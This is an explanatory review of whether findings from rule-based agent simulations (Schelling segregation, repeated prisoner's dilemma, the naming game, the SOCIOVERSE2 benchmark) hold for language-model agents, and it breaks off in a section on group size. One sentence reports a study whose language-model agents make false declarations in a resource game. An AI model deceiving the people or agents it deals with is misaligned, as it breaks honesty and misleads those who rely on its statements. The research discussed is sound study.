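# Do results from rule-based simulated agents transfer to language model agents?

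## What is being compared, and what would count as transfer?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many small programs, called agents, each act on local information and together produce a pattern across the whole group. Social scientists, economists and ecologists have used such models for decades to study segregation, markets, epidemics and shared resources. In nearly all of that work the agents are rule-based, meaning that each follows a rule the modeller wrote. A newer kind of agent instead sends a description of its situation to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and carries out the action given in the model's output. Agents like these now trade, negotiate and share resources, so it matters whether the older findings hold for them. A finding transfers if it still holds when language model agents replace the rule-based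 ones in the same setting.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is the standard example of the older, rule-based method. Red and blue agents sit on a grid, and the only rule is that an agent moves to a random empty cell if the share of its neighbours with its own colour falls below a threshold. Even a modest preference for similar neighbours can sort the grid into large clusters of one colour, although nothing in the program refers to clusters. According to *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026), modellers like explicit rules because anyone can inspect how an agent decides, rerun the simulation under the same conditions and study how the local rule shapes the global outcome.

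Small changes to the rules or starting conditions of an agent-based model can have large effects. For this reason, *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, a paper on conservation policy, describes these models as better for exploring which mechanisms could produce a pattern than for predicting real behaviour. A result from such a model depends on the rule that produced it, and removing that rule is a bigger change than adjusting a parameter.

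### A game to measure with

Much of the evidence comes from games, in the technical sense of a situation where each player's result depends on what the others choose too. A payoff is the number that the game assigns to a player for each combination of choices. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and with simple numbers the payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
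|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| You defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated. The game is therefore a social dilemma, meaning that each player gains by defecting but all would be better off if all cooperated.

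A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches alone from mutual defection drops from 1 to 0, while one who switches alone from mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* notes that repetition is the standard way to escape mutual defection, because players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection later.

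### Three kinds of rule-based agent

The simplest rule-based agent has a fixed strategy. Its moves can vary with the other player's moves, but the rule for choosing them never changes. Tit-for-tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates first and then repeats the other player's last move. Grim, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever.

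An imitator can change strategy by copying someone else. This is the usual agent of evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population when agents copy the more successful ones more often. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, set out a copying rule that modellers still use. The simulation picks two agents at random, and one adopts the other's strategy with probability

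p = 1/(1 + exp(-β(payoff of other - own payoff)))

The number β (zero or higher) sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0, the probability of copying is always one half, so strategies spread or vanish by luck. If the other agent is one point ahead, the probability is about 0.73 at β = 1 and above 0.99 at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the probability approaches 1 if the other agent did better and 0 if it did worse. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026), which uses the same rule, calls β the choice intensity.

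The prisoner's dilemma shows how β affects a population. Traulsen and colleagues simulated 20 agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, which is the game above with a point added to each cell. The rule depends only on payoff differences, so the extra point changes nothing. When every agent plays every other, a defector's total is always 21 points above a cooperator's. If the population starts with ten of each, cooperators take over completely half the time at β = 0. By the paper's formula, their chance falls to about 11% at β = 0.01 and to below one in a billion at β = 0.1.

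A simple learner adjusts to its own payoffs instead of copying others. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* examines an aspiration-based scheme, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat a move if the payoff was above the level that satisfies it, and less likely if the payoff was below. Q-learning, common in studies of pricing, instead keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value. Learners matter here because they can learn to cooperate without strategies evolving, which *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* treats as an alternative where an evolutionary explanation is unlikely.

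### One decision of a language model agent

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that builds the prompt, processes the answer and keeps track of the state. For example, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which language model agents on a network played repeated rounds of a version of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours.

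At the start of a round, the simulation has numbers recording who is connected to whom, what each agent did and what each earned. The harness writes the relevant part as text, for instance that two of the agent's four neighbours cooperated last round and that the agent earned 14 units. It puts this text into a prompt, typically with the rules, the goal and the permitted answers. Some experimenters add a persona, a description of identity and motives.

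The agent's memory also has to pass through the prompt, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Here the harness supplied only the previous round. Other designs supply the full history or a summary the model wrote earlier.

The model then assigns probabilities to possible continuations and the software samples from them, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation on one call and defection on the next. The harness parses the output by searching the text for a permitted action, and passes "cooperate" or "defect" to the simulation. The simulation then computes payoffs just as it would for a rule-based agent.

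Any of these steps can go wrong in ways that a written rule cannot. Blando and colleagues had a language model do one small job for one Schelling agent, which was to read descriptions of its neighbours and count each as similar or different by calling one of two functions. The smaller models they tried sometimes misclassified a neighbour, called the wrong function or became unusable when there were several neighbours to process. In a large simulation, errors like these could be mistaken for a social phenomenon.

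An imitator with a low β and a language model agent can both choose randomly, but the modeller sets the imitator's β and so knows its sensitivity to payoffs, whereas nobody sets that sensitivity in a language model. The temperature setting, which makes the sampling of text more or less random, is no substitute. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave their agents temperatures at random, the distribution of cooperation hardly changed. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, reviews the evidence on how such agents choose and concludes that they behave more like noisy samplers than like maximisers of expected payoff.

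The first thing a rule-based agent lacks is prior knowledge. A language model has processed a great deal of writing about cooperation, fairness and very likely the prisoner's dilemma itself, and it starts the first round with that knowledge. The nine models in the network experiment had the same payoffs and the same network but settled into markedly different levels of cooperation, so the environment can't explain the differences.

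Language model agents also add sensitivity to wording. A rule-based agent handles a two-point fine as a subtraction, but a language model agent reads a sentence about the fine, which could be worded in many ways. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that a test with a single sentence measures the effect of that wording on that model, and its method repeats each test across many paraphrases and several models.

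Language model agents can also talk. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) puts both kinds of agent into the same resource game. Its language model agents read statements in ordinary language, make their own declarations, which can be false, and respond to what their neighbours do. A modeller can give rule-based agents signals too, but has to decide beforehand what the signals are and how the agents react to them.

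### Stand-ins for people, or actors in their own right

Researchers use language model agents for two different purposes, each with its own standard of success. Many use them as stand-ins for people. The economist John Horton proposed in 2023 that language models could serve as simulated economic agents, and *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) follows him by having a model play bank depositors. Agents used this way have to behave as people do, and the paper acknowledges that showing this requires extensive validation.

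In other work, the agents are actors in their own right, not representations of humans in a model. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way and the other pays it compensation. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to study populations of such agents as a separate subject from the simulation of human society. They distinguish these agents from older software by their autonomy. In their view, trading programs that execute a pre-programmed strategy form a society of the firms that run them rather than of the programs themselves.

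The question of transfer is whether results from rule-based simulations predict what language model agents themselves will do. An agent could imitate a person poorly and still behave exactly as an old simulation predicts, or it could equally imitate a person well and behave differently from the prediction.

### When cooperation pays

Repetition gives the prisoner's dilemma a sharp prediction to test. Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another round with the same partner, and that the partner plays Grim. A player who always cooperates expects

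2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 - δ)

A player who defects at once gets 3 in the first round and then 1 in every later round, because the partner never forgives:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 - δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 2/(1 - δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 - δ). Multiplying by (1 - δ) gives 2 ≥ 3 - 2δ, so δ ≥ 1/2. A player who defects gains one point now and loses one point in every round that follows. At δ = 1/2, an average of one round follows, so the gain equals the expected loss. The chance of another round never changes, so the same calculation applies whenever the player considers defecting. Two Grim players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2.

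Even so, cooperation may not happen, because permanent defection on both sides remains an equilibrium at every value of δ. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) derives a second threshold, above which Grim earns more than always defecting for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to do either. With these payoffs it is 2/3. The same threshold applies to a large population of imitators who play the repeated game in pairs and start as half Grim players and half permanent defectors. At δ = 0.6 cooperation could sustain itself, but the defectors in this population earn more at the outset and the others copy them. The switch from defection to cooperation comes near δ = 1/2 only if almost everyone starts with Grim, so a rule-based prediction should always state its starting mix of strategies.

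A theorem that Kang proves about AI agents has a similar gap. If the agents form beliefs about their opponents' strategies from the history of play, respond by sampling from those beliefs, and do not rule out the true strategies from the start, then in a broad class of repeated games their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. This guarantees stability, but above 1/2 both lasting cooperation and lasting defection would satisfy the theorem, so it is not enough to predict which will occur.

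### Four levels of transfer

*Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) introduced the term "docking" for testing whether two models can produce the same results. With language model agents, it helps to specify what counts as the same result. One example is a matched comparison, an experiment that gives both kinds of agent the same environment, information and possible actions. The rule-based population in this example is the one that cooperates at 1/2 or above and defects below.

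The weakest form of transfer is a shared endpoint. At δ = 0.9, both the rule-based agents and the language model agents end up cooperating. One such match is weak evidence of transfer, because a model that is generally agreeable would cooperate at 0.9 and also at 0.1, where the prediction is defection.

The path transfers only if language model agents take the same course to the final state as the rule-based agents. If a minority of imitators begins with Grim and the strategy spreads, cooperation rises gradually as agents copy one another. Language model agents might instead cooperate from the first round and reach the same final state without the gradual rise. Anyone who wants to know how long a new norm takes to become established, or how bad things get before then, needs the path to transfer.

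For governance, the level of comparison that usually matters is the response, meaning whether behaviour changes in the same direction when an incentive changes. Here that means more cooperation as δ rises. The evidence is divided. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of devices for sustaining cooperation, found that language models were insensitive to δ when they simply played repeatedly. When they could see one another's reputations, they cooperated more as the chance of future rounds fell, the opposite of the expected response. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents gossip about one another, most models cooperated more as the weight on the future rose, especially those built to reason at length. The games and prompts differ too much to say which result is typical.

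Even a response in the right direction can mislead. Suppose language model agents cooperate more as δ rises, but switch from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating at 0.8. They would match the rule-based endpoint at 0.3 and at 0.9, but a designer who trusted the rule-based threshold of 1/2 and set δ at 0.6 would get mostly defection. People don't switch sharply at the threshold either. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had human subjects play against a program they knew followed Grim, with payoffs that also put the threshold at 1/2. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, where a player who calculated perfectly would have gone from 0% to 100%.

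The most demanding level is the mechanism, meaning that the same cause produces the result. In the network experiment, which compared models with human players, the best-matching model reproduced the course of human cooperation, an early decline and then a plateau. But its agents differed from one another much less than people do, and they adjusted to their neighbours' previous moves in a different pattern. So the endpoint and path can roughly agree even when the decision rule differs. This also happens among rule-based agents. Both imitation and aspiration-based learning can produce cooperation on networks, but aspiration-based learning also explains why individuals cooperate conditionally on their neighbours, which is hard to explain with evolutionary models.

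Differences in mechanism show up when conditions change. The switch at 0.8 has at least two possible explanations. The agents may be weighing payoffs while doubting their partners, since by the arithmetic above, 0.8 is where cooperation becomes worthwhile for a player who gives the partner only a one-in-four chance of playing Grim. Or the model may simply treat "an 80% chance" as the point where a future counts as likely. Raising the payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 3.5 would distinguish the two explanations. The threshold for Grim would rise from 1/2 to 0.6, so agents that weigh payoffs with the same doubts should switch somewhere above 0.8, while agents that respond to the phrase should still switch at 0.8.

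## Do classic simulation results survive when a language model replaces the rule?

Most of the classic simulations that researchers have rerun with language model agents end in much the same state as the originals. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the decision the language model made. In one experiment, it only counted neighbours, and the original rule still determined the action. In others, the language model chose the action, sometimes from the same number the rule uses and sometimes from a description in words. Schelling's model has been rerun in each of these ways, so the differences are easiest to see there.

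### Schelling's model step by step

A run starts from a random layout with some cells left empty. The program picks one agent at a time and calculates

share of similar neighbours = same colour / (same colour + other colour)

The agent moves if this share is below the threshold, and the run ends when nobody wants to move.

Suppose each agent needs at least 3/8 (37.5%) of its neighbours to share its colour. A red agent with two red neighbours and three blue ones stays, because its share is 40%. If one of the red neighbours moves away, the share drops to 25% and the agent moves too. Any red agents it leaves behind then have one fewer red neighbour, and any blue agents near its new cell have a lower share of blue neighbours, so one move can set off several more. *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with this threshold and 180 agents of each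 colour on a 20 × 20 grid. At a random start, about half of an agent's neighbours share its colour. When the process ended after 16 rounds, the average was 77%, roughly twice the threshold.

Whether Schelling's model produces segregation depends on details such as how dissatisfied agents move. In Schelling's original version, a dissatisfied agent moves to the nearest cell that would satisfy it, while in many later versions it moves to a random empty cell. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 variants of the moving procedure. In 14 of them, the population stayed mixed at low thresholds and segregated above a threshold that was usually between 0.35 and 0.5. Another 20 segregated in the same way, but the segregation broke down at a higher threshold, usually between 0.5 and 0.8, because too few cells could satisfy such demanding agents.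 Ten variants never clearly segregated, and the behaviour of the last ten depended on how far the agents searched.

Schelling's model therefore makes the famous prediction that mild preferences can segregate a population, and in many variants it also predicts that very strong preferences fail to do so.

### A language model that only counts

The smallest change is to keep the rule and have a language model supply its input. Blando and colleagues tested small models on this job in isolation, where they sometimes failed, and also ran a full simulation with a model that had passed all their checks. One of about 320 agents used the language model. Its prompt assigned it to a team that likes either blue or red and represented each neighbour with a sentence, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". Ordinary code then applied the threshold to the model's count and made any move.

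The share of satisfied agents rose from about 0.65 to nearly 1 within 60 steps both with and without the language model, and the researchers' statistical tests showed no difference between the two curves. The tests could hardly have shown one, because the language model controlled a single agent, about 0.3% of the population, while the researchers allowed each estimate a confidence interval up to 0.1 wide. The curves would probably have looked the same if that agent had misjudged every neighbour.

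The experiment is more informative about running time. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the written rule and 8,917 seconds with one language model agent, which helps explain why so many comparisons of this kind are small.

### Ten classic models with the whole decision replaced

*SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader matched comparison. It covers ten classic agent-based models, each with between 40 and 810 agents: road traffic, crowd evacuation, flocking, a foraging economy called Sugarscape, the minority game, a prisoner's dilemma tournament, Schelling's model, civil unrest, rumour spread and opinion formation. Each simulation has two versions, one in which agents follow a written rule and one in which a language model chooses their actions. Both versions give agents the same observations and permitted actions. The figures come from an earlier study,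 *Employing large language models in agent-based social science simulations* (2025), which *SOCIOVERSE2* cites as a release of code and results on GitHub.

To measure agreement, they chose a few outcomes for each simulation, such as average speed and flow for traffic. The reference value for each outcome is its average over ten runs with the written rule. A run's consistency score is one minus the root-mean-square relative deviation from those references:

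score = 1 - √(average of ((run's value - reference) / reference)²)

Flocking, for example, has four outcomes. If a run matches three of them exactly and misses the fourth by 20%, the average squared deviation is 0.04/4 = 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the score is 0.9. A run that misses all four by 10% gets the same score.

| What made the decisions | Runs of each simulation | Average score over the ten |
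|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 10 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 0.900 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 0.898 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3 | 0.885 |

The written rule scores 0.911 rather than 1 because its own runs vary by chance. That score is therefore the practical maximum, and the best language model came within about 0.01 of it. The same simulations produced high or low scores for all three models, so the task mattered more than the choice of model.

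Each simulation was run only three times, so a gap of 0.01 or a close match on any one simulation could easily be chance. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 dating from 2024 and Qwen3-235B from 2025. Newer models probably calculate more accurately, which would help where these models did badly, but we can't tell from these results whether newer models would make the same choices.

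A larger problem is that the scores for Schelling's model, the most stable in the benchmark, don't directly measure whether the colours separated. They use the number of satisfied residents at the start and at the end. The random starting layout largely determines the first number, and everyone can be satisfied at the end without being segregated. At the benchmark's threshold of 0.3, every resident would be satisfied in a layout where half of each resident's neighbours shared their colour. The rumour score has a similar weakness, because one of its two numbers is the size of the connected network, which the agents' decisions don't affect.

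The score is also higher for runs that are closer to the rule's average. In the minority game, where agents try to pick the less popular of two options, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the written rule because their runs were closer to the rule's ten-run average than the rule's own runs usually were. The models matched the typical outcome well, but a designer who cares about rare bad outcomes also needs them to reproduce how much the rule's runs vary.

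### Where the match was weaker

The widest gap was in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, where fixed strategies play one another in turn. Written strategies produce almost the same scores every time, so normal variation does not hide a language model's deviations, and all three models fell well below the rule. A single mistake can have lasting effects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players who cooperate each earn 2 points per round. If one defects once by mistake, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they alternate between 3 points and 0 and average 1.5. The tournament mostly tests how exactly a model can carry out a set strategy, so it is weak evidence about how language model agents play when they are free to choose.

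Opinion formation had the lowest scores, but for a different reason. In this simulation, each agent moves towards the average of the opinions within a set distance of its own, and the population settles into clusters. The score is based on the number of clusters at three such distances. A run with four clusters instead of three deviates by a third, so even the written rule scored badly against its own average, and the language models did at least as well. Opinion formation is also the only one of the ten simulations whose score covers several values of a parameter, so it comes closest to testing how a result changes with a parameter.

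In Boids, the standard flocking model, each simulated bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, moves towards the average position of those nearby, and matches their average velocity. Flocking was hard for the language models because each agent's action is a direction, and small errors in direction immediately affect how tightly the flock holds together. The three language models' scores differed more on flocking than on the other flow simulations. Continuous movement alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because crowd evacuation also uses it and the language models stayed close to the rule there.

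A separate comparison had a similar result. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) gave a GPT model one prompt for each of the three rules and ran three birds for five steps, in 30 trials with the same starting positions as a rule-based version. The rule-based birds were better at staying together and at keeping their distance, and their results varied less. The language model version took about 300 times as long.

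Three birds over five steps provide little evidence about group patterns, but the test does suggest why the individual steps went wrong. The written rule for staying together includes a number for how much each bird moves towards the others. The prompt's instruction was only to "move slightly", so the model had to turn "slightly" into a number. Rahman and colleagues attribute the extra variation to loose phrases like this.

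### Is the result already in the prompt?

When a language model does match the rule, one objection is that the prompt builds in the match. If the prompt contains the share of similar neighbours and the threshold, the model just has to compare two numbers, so a segregated grid shows only that it can follow instructions. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) develops this objection through a thought experiment about the Bass model, which describes how a new product spreads.

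In the Bass model, if F(t) is the fraction of people who have adopted the product by time t, the rate of new adoption is

f(t) = [p + q·F(t)]·[1 - F(t)]

Here p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of people who have already adopted. The last bracket is the fraction of people who haven't adopted yet. In the agent-based version, each agent has two chances to adopt at every step. One has probability p, and the other has probability q times the share of its neighbours who have adopted. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.15, an agent with four adopters among ten neighbours has chances of 1% and 6%, or about 7% together.

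Zeng and colleagues imagine rebuilding this with 100 language model agents. One persona, Novy, is keen on new technology, and another, Stony, is a cautious traditionalist. They talk once per simulated year, and then Stony decides whether to adopt.

If the modeller tells Stony how many friends have adopted and how the price compares with a limit, the conversations make no difference and the simulation is a rule-based model again. If Stony decides from the conversations alone, someone has to build a memory, keep the talk on the product, and keep Stony in character while still allowing a change of mind. The simulation then gives an adoption curve, but there is no p or q to adjust to find out what produced it. The paper concludes that language model agents are a poor substitute for rules when the aim is to explain a group pattern.

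Part of this argument, that a short chat is a doubtful stand-in for a year of human thinking, applies only when the agents are meant to model people. If the agents themselves are the subject, the chat is the behavior being studied. The point about rules in prompts applies in both cases.

In a second experiment by Rahman and colleagues, language model agents beat a classical method that copies how ants find short routes, because the prompt described how their choices should change during the run. In this method, simulated ants choose between a short path and a long one and leave a chemical trail that attracts later ants. The first prompt gave the model basic facts such as the paths' lengths and trail strengths, and the agents did not explore at all. The final prompt also stated the current phase of the run and included instructions to choose fairly randomly early on and take the better path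 late. With that prompt, the agents picked the short path 52% of the time in the early phase and 100% in the late phase. The classical version went from 61% to 73% in the same 18 rounds and needed about 200 rounds to reach 98%.

*Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models* (Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum, 2025) distinguishes prompts that spell out what to do under each condition from prompts that state general principles and rely on what the model already knows. It uses the first kind for ants and the second for flocking. The principles in the flocking prompt are still the three rules of Boids: alignment, cohesion and separation.

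### What happens with a richer prompt

The best reply to the objection so far is a further test on Schelling's model by Zhang and colleagues, with the threshold at 3/8. In one version the language model received the same neighbourhood statistics as the rule. In the other, the prompt described the neighbourhood in ordinary language and gave each agent a persona that included the cost of moving, patience and confidence in the status quo. (The paper lists 400 agents on a 20 × 20 grid, which would leave no empty cell to move to, so one of those numbers is probably wrong.)

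With the bare statistics, every agent was satisfied by step 12, and the run followed the same course as the rule-based one. With the richer prompt this took until step 18, because agents that weighed the cost of moving were slower to leave. Both populations ended fully segregated. In this test, the final state transferred with both prompts, but the path to it transferred only when the prompt contained no more than the rule uses. Since the agents behaved differently with the richer prompt and still reached the same state, they can't all have been copying the rule.

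That answers only part of the objection. In Schelling's model, a patient agent moves later, but the arrangements in which everyone is content stay the same. As long as dissatisfied agents eventually leave, patience mainly affects how long the process takes. The richer prompt changed how quickly agents acted on a preference but left the preference largely unchanged. A harder test would let the language model determine the preference.

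An anonymous draft, *Social Context Matters*, comes close to this. Its 50 agents lived on a 15 × 15 grid, and the sample prompts give an agent an identity and some things to consider, but no threshold. Segregation varied with the groups' labels, which would not have happened with a written threshold. On a scale where 0.5 means fully mixed and 1 means fully segregated, red and blue residents reached 0.68, high-income and working-class households 0.54, Black and White families 0.82, and liberals and conservatives 0.93.

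The draft's results call for caution. It reports an average of 61.6 completely isolated agents in the political version, although there were only 50 agents, and its table lists a single run for four of the five versions, while the text describes at least ten runs. Besides using different labels, the prompts gave the agents different reasons to move. The political one mentions "shared values", and the income one mentions property values and amenities. Still, the differences between versions are large and in a plausible direction. They are consistent with the view that language model agents segregate much as Schelling's do when they are given his agents' preference, and that the outcome is much less predictable otherwise.

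Richer information also changed the result in opinion dynamics. Zhang and colleagues include an experiment by Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) that simulated 1,000 Twitter users during three American social movements. Language models reading tweets and profiles controlled 300 influential users, and one of five standard opinion rules controlled the rest. In all 15 combinations of rule and movement, the simulated average opinion tracked the real one more closely than it did with the rule alone. For the MeToo movement, the best correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The models may have known from their training how some of these events turned out, which could partly explain the better fit. But the comparison held each rule and its parameters fixed, so the language model agents must have moved the group's opinions away from what the rule predicted.

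A result can also be built in through the model's memory of its training data. Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, described the segregation problem to a language model and had it write the agents' rule. The model wrote a rule very close to Schelling's. Under its rule, an agent moves if a score based on similar neighbours and nearby vacancies falls below the agent's preference. They warn that the model may have recognised a famous example from its training data. A language model agent could also recognise the example if its prompt mentions red and blue residents on a grid, even if the prompt leaves out the rule.

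The less famous of Schelling's two predictions could help show whether language model agents are responding to their surroundings or recalling a known result. When Tang and Törnberg ran their generated rule with different preferences, segregation was highest at preferences between 0.5 and 0.6 and lowest below 0.1 and above 0.7. Language model agents that weigh their surroundings as the rule does should show the same rise and fall. If they are repeating the well-known result that preferences lead to segregation, they would probably keep segregating above 0.7.

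## Do language model populations form conventions and avoid crowding as simple models predict?

The naming game simulates how a group with nobody in charge settles on a convention, such as a word for an object. Language model populations usually do settle on a shared word, as the game predicts, but which word wins and how large a minority it takes to overturn it depend heavily on the model. Researchers have argued in print about whether the agents in this game respond to one another or repeat a result from their training data. The minority game poses nearly the opposite problem, because its players gain by choosing what most of the others don't. In that game, copies of one strong model have tended to crowd onto the same side.

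### How the naming game works

Each agent starts with an empty list of words for one object. At every step, the simulation picks a speaker and a hearer at random. The speaker utters a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer's list already contains that word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the word.

Suppose a speaker with "dax" and "blip" on its list says "dax". A hearer that has only "blip" adds "dax" to its list. If the hearer already has "dax" and "wug", both agents keep only "dax". Lists grow at first as words spread, then shrink as agents delete the alternatives after successful exchanges, until the whole population has the same single word. The rules treat all words alike, so each word has the same chance of becoming the shared one.

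The second prediction concerns a committed minority, a group of agents that always use the same word. If everyone uses "dax" except for a few agents committed to "wug", a hearer that meets one of them adds "wug" to its list but will probably hear "dax" next and delete "wug". With more committed agents, hearers that have both words hear "wug" often enough to drop "dax" instead, and then they spread "wug" themselves. The critical mass is the share of committed agents needed to switch the whole population to "wug". It is between 10% and 40% in theoretical models, and was about 25% in a laboratory experiment with people.

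### What language model populations did

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested a version of this game with Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population consisted of copies of one model. In the main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and both agents in a pair picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the letters in a random order each time and described the agent's last five interactions. The stated goal was to maximise the agent's own points, and the prompt did not mention a population.

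With each of the four models, the agents settled on a shared letter, in three cases by the fifteenth round. Their curves stayed close to the naming game's. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing among all 26 letters.

Some letters were more likely to win than others, however. In a simpler version with only Q and M, agents with no history picked each letter about equally often, so by symmetry M should have won about 20 of 40 runs. It won all 40 with Llama 3 and with Llama 3.1, and 36 with Llama 2. With Claude it won 26, which could be chance.

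The bias came from how the models responded to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that first played M and saw Q, then played Q and saw M, chose M next 85% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have chosen Q 85% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up over many meetings.

They also affect the critical mass. The researchers started populations in full agreement on one letter, added agents committed to the other, and counted how many it took to overturn the convention.

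| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only three of the eight figures fall between 10% and 40%. The 0% figure is for Llama 3.1 populations, which abandoned Q without any committed agents. Each figure comes from at most ten runs (three for Llama 3), so the percentages are rough. But chance is unlikely to explain a spread from 0% to 67%.

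*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the critical mass varies. It depends on which convention is in place, which one the minority promotes and, up to a point, the size of the population. For one pair of words in one model, 3% of the population was enough to change the convention in one direction, but the reverse change took more than 63%. A critical mass measured for one pair of words is therefore a poor guide to how stable another convention will be.

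*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on a naming game with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models formed a convention in at least 90% of runs. Nine of those ten were also tested with a committed minority. The smallest tested minority that succeeded in at least half the runs was 20% for two models, 30% for two and 40% for three. For the other two, no minority up to 40% did.

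In Bin Tareaf's first runs, every agent saw the names in the same order, and conventions seemed to form with hardly any negotiation. When each agent got its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Even then, agreement came two to 28 times faster than in the classical naming game, because the agents still tended to favour the same names. These models therefore reached a shared convention, as the naming game predicts, but they did not get there in the way it predicts.

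### Was the result already in the training data?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have reproduced research they were trained on. They showed 14 language models the game's instructions and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the players would converge. On this view, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the agents worked out a convention together or reproduced a familiar one. Rewording the instructions wouldn't help much, because models could still recognize the type of game from its payoffs.

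They also point to a rule in the experiment's code that deletes an agent's other words after a match, which would by itself make later matches more likely. The original team defends the rule as a standard part of the naming game. Conventions also form without the rule, which is a better answer. In the team's later work on group size, agents can choose either of two words every time and remember only their last five interactions, and nearly all of those populations still converge.

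On the training data, *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) first reports that every model tested, when asked, answered that it was playing against a single partner. The advice to stick with a successful word is sound for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different words.

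Early in the game, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their letter after a success 99.4% of the time and switched to their partner's letter after a failure 97.3% of the time. If agents followed only these two rules, the population would never agree, because a Q player and an M player who met would swap letters, leaving the number of agents using each letter unchanged. Agreement has to come from how the model weighs a longer history, and none of the answers Barrie and Törnberg collected explains how it does this.

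The reply also argues that agents following a memorised script would not give in to a committed minority. This is less convincing, because any agent that tries to match its recent partners will switch once enough of them use a new word, regardless of where it learned to match them. The populations that spontaneously abandoned Q are stronger evidence, because the theory of coordination games gives no reason to leave a convention that works, and the models differed in whether they did so.

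Barrie and Törnberg show that the models recognise the game, so convergence alone is weak evidence of anything new. The reply shows that recognition alone doesn't explain which word the agents settle on, how fast they do so, or how easily a minority can overturn it. Neither side can show where the agents' way of weighing history came from. It could have come from the training text, since "go with what you have seen most" is a common idea.

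If language model agents converge because they recognise the game, a simple model that predicts convergence is still right. Its predictions may fail in settings the agents wouldn't recognise, or where nobody has specified a score. Anagnou and Salge (2026) stress the second problem in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. The experimenters told the agents to maximise points and gave points for matching, and such payoffs are known to produce conventions. A purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while being helpful to the supplier's agent has no such score, so we can't predict from these experiments which conventions it would form.

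### Larger groups and the same winner

In the symmetric naming game, each of two words wins half the time, whatever the population's size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that language model populations depart further from these equal odds as they grow. They tested eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B.

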